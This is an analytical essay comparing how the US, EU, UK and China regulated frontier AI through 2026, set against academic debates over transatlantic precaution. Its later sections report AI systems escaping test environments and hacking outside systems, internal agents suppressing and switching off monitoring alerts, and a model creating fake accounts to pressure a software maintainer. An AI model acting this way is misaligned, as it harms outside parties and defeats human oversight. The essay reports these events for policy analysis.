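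Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues call this highly implausible in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013), because the 5% or 6% of risks that moved towards Europe would have to be many times more important than all the others. That reply is too strong, because risks that did not move cannot offset those that did. The relevant comparison is between the 21 risks that shifted one way and the 14 that shifted the other. Their better reply is that since 1990 the United States has been more cautious than Europe on tobacco and fine particles in the air, which are among the largest killers.

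Vogel's evidence has the opposite problem: he chose prominent cases and could not show that they were typical. He also considered only risks caused by business, which left out terrorism and catching mad cow disease from donated blood. The United States was more cautious than Europe about both. The reviewer in LSE's *Book Review* (2012) found the cases well researched but not always convincing. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, a synopsis of the rival book, accept its conclusion that claims of a more precautionary Europe rest largely on stereotypes.

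A random sample is not obviously the better guide for predicting AI policy, though, because it describes the typical risk, and frontier AI is famous, expensive and politically charged, like the cases Vogel picked. The two camps' points of agreement are more useful. Both reject the idea that fixed national cultures determine how governments regulate. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, had already tried five kinds of explanation, including political systems, legal systems and trade protection, and found that none fully fitted the pattern.

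Wiener and colleagues also point out that the timing of appraisal rules is hard to reconcile with the view that these rules drive policy. The United States adopted regulatory impact analysis at least a decade before 1990, and the EU adopted it from 2001. If such analysis restrains caution, American caution should have dropped earlier than Vogel says it did, and European caution should have dropped after 2001.

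Neither book helps much with the other two governments. Hammitt and colleagues counted Britain as part of Europe and did not study China.

### Two presidents and two circulars

Frontier AI would probably count as a sixth full reversal under Hammitt and colleagues' scoring rules. The United States would score as more precautionary for 2023, because in October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, while the EU had only a draft law. The EU would score as more precautionary from 2024, when it adopted the AI Act.

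The timing of the American reversal is strong evidence that the appraisal rules did not cause it. When Biden signed his order on October 30, 2023, the 2003 version of Circular A-4 was in force. Ten days later, the Office of Management and Budget published a version that gave more weight to catastrophes. That version was still in force when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the budget office restored the 2003 version in February. In any case, the circular did not apply to either president's order.

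Three days after the revocation, Trump signed another order that made American dominance in AI the government's aim. Some of Biden's policy survived, mainly on national security, such as government testing of models for dangerous abilities. This fits a narrower kind of tradition, since Wiener and colleagues found that the United States was more cautious than Europe about terrorism. Which tradition a government draws on may depend on whether it sees frontier AI as a possible weapon or as a consumer product, so tradition predicts very little until the government has made that judgment.

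Party affiliation explains much less at the state level. In November 2025 a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general urged Congress not to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Florida's Republican attorney general filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public, including children. Vogel observed in 2012 that when federal regulation stalled, states, especially California, adopted rules modelled on the EU's. California's frontier-model law fits that pattern fairly well, though it requires less than the AI Act.

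### What the EU postponed, and what it kept

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, has been in force since July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act mostly identifies by their use, and left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
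|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce the model duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
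| Ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The postponed duties cover data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. An employer that wants software to rank job applicants will therefore wait longer for proof that the software works properly. Public bodies and some companies must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk reports that this duty, too, now applies from December 2, 2027.

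The EU set the original dates in 2024 and moved them in 2026. In between, the treaty article on precaution stayed the same, but the politics changed. The European elections of 2024 moved Parliament to the right, and companies complained that the rules would hold them back. In the proposal for the Omnibus, which the Council of the EU has published, the Commission promised a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly implementation". The Commission also had a practical reason to move the dates, since the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

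The Omnibus is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot show which is right. Lawmakers delayed the rules on ordinary harms and kept those on the worst ones, as precaution would recommend. But lobbying could also explain this choice, because thousands of European firms make or use high-risk systems, while the strictest duties on models fall mostly on a few American companies.

The EU requires approval before anyone can plant a genetically modified crop, but it requires none for a frontier model. If it had followed its usual approach to products whose dangers scientists dispute, it would probably have required a licence for frontier models.

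### Signatures at three summits

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Statements from later summits focused less on catastrophe and more on access to AI and its benefits.

| | United States | United Kingdom | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
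| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Nominated an adviser to the 2026 International AI Safety Report | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A change of president explains the first American switch. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The change of president does not explain the second switch, because Trump was president in both 2025 and 2026. The New Delhi text asked only for voluntary steps, which made it easy to sign. The United States had nominated an adviser to the previous edition of the safety report, so its absence from the 2026 list was also a change.

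Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for its own reasons. Its officials said the text was too vague about global governance and covered national security too lightly. Labour had replaced the Conservatives since Bletchley, but refusing to sign on those grounds did not amount to rejecting the warning of catastrophe.

China signed all three texts, but this does not strongly support either explanation. None of them bound it to do anything, and signing in Paris let it appear more cooperative than the United States.

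### The summer of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 are a better test, because all four governments learned of the same events within weeks. On July 21 OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the system had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. *Brief independent investigation* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored.

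Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and by September 9 it had described four such cases. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems.

By early December officials had said a great deal and imposed very little.

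| Government | What officials said | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Fears of AI destroying humanity are a "hoax", then guardrails are acceptable | Set up a task force without statutory authority |
| California | The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | Sued OpenAI |
| EU | AI must stay under human direction | Sent formal requests for information; opened no formal case |
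| UK | Ministers take the warnings "extremely seriously" | Proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill |
| China | Models have broken out of test environments | Published guidance; began work on a mandatory standard for agents |

None of them appears to have brought a new duty on frontier developers into force in response.

### Washington and Sacramento

President Trump's statements on AI risk went back and forth, but the law did not change. On September 14, eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement, he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced his Super Intelligence Force. In early November, around the midterm elections, he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told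 foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

Circular A-4 was the same on all four dates, so it cannot explain the changes in tone. The incidents alone do not explain them either, because the "hoax" remark came after the most serious incident. Rivalry with China is the most consistent theme, since Trump made even his support for guardrails conditional on it.

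California acted through the courts. On November 16 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance", an old legal term for conduct that harms the community at large. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The complaint cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state blames poor security practices for the attack.

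*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta called the hack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. It also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the problem is that common, OpenAI can fairly complain about being the only defendant, but the public is in more danger than if only one company had been careless.

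The suit is the best evidence in this episode for an American regulatory tradition. Hammitt and colleagues mention scholars who regard American regulation as unusually legalistic and adversarial, and a state suing a company for endangering the public fits that account well. The suit also involves a rough cost-benefit test, since a Californian court generally has to decide that the harm outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct before it can find a public nuisance. But the federal government had the same tradition and did not sue. A tradition of litigation can explain why California chose a lawsuit, but not why California acted when the federal government did not.

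### Brussels

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. Lawmakers had fixed that date two years earlier, so the timing was a coincidence. If the incident had happened in the summer of 2025, the office could have asked for documents but could not have punished a company for refusing.

The AI Office used its powers quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24. In them, the office asked about security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin. Uuk adds that the office's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

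The Commission's next step is less certain. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson says the Commission has only sent requests and is still assessing the replies. The formal cases that Bloomberg expected could slip to January. They could end in fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Because of the Act's research exemption, officials may argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research.

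The Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident has to be. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

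Precaution shaped this response mostly through a law that the EU had passed before the shock. The AI Office decides separately whether to fine anyone, and the American government may try to influence that decision. Enforcement also depends on the office's capacity. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40, and they have to check the claims of some of the richest companies in the world.

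### London and Beijing

In a July test by the British government's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published an account in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and said that no harm had resulted.

Britain has now had three prime ministers from two parties since Bletchley, and none has passed binding safety rules for frontier developers. This may be because Britain still relies on foreign companies, rather than because of a regulatory tradition. The business secretary's main argument against compulsory testing was that Britain could lose access to foreign models, and nothing in the Green Book favours voluntary testing over a law.

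China is the hardest of the four to test because it has had the same leadership throughout. Its standards committee added escapes from test environments to its September guidance, so the incidents probably influenced the text, but the companies in the publicised cases were American, and Chinese regulators had no domestic company to question about them. The October draft export controls would restrict what leaves China but would do little to stop an agent escaping inside it. The incidents may also influence the mandatory standard for agents, although officials approved work on it in July and may have planned it well before OpenAI's announcement.

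### Where the companies are based

Where AI companies are based explains much of the difference without any appeal to tradition. The EU questions American companies, the American government prefers task forces to rules, Britain worries about access, and China guards its technology. Europe was also more lenient when its own companies were at risk, if Ebers is right that France and Germany lobbied over the AI Act's computing threshold to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

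California is the obvious exception. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and the state depends on technology companies for jobs and tax revenue, yet it passed the first American law on catastrophic AI risk and then sued one of them. The federal government's June 2026 order against Anthropic is a weaker exception, because it restricted only who could use two of the company's models.

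The new Congress should provide a cleaner test than any of these cases. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites from the Financial Times. If Congress passes a law on frontier AI in 2027, the election will be the most likely reason, because Circular A-4 does not apply to statutes. President Trump could veto such a law. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress but expects this to take time.
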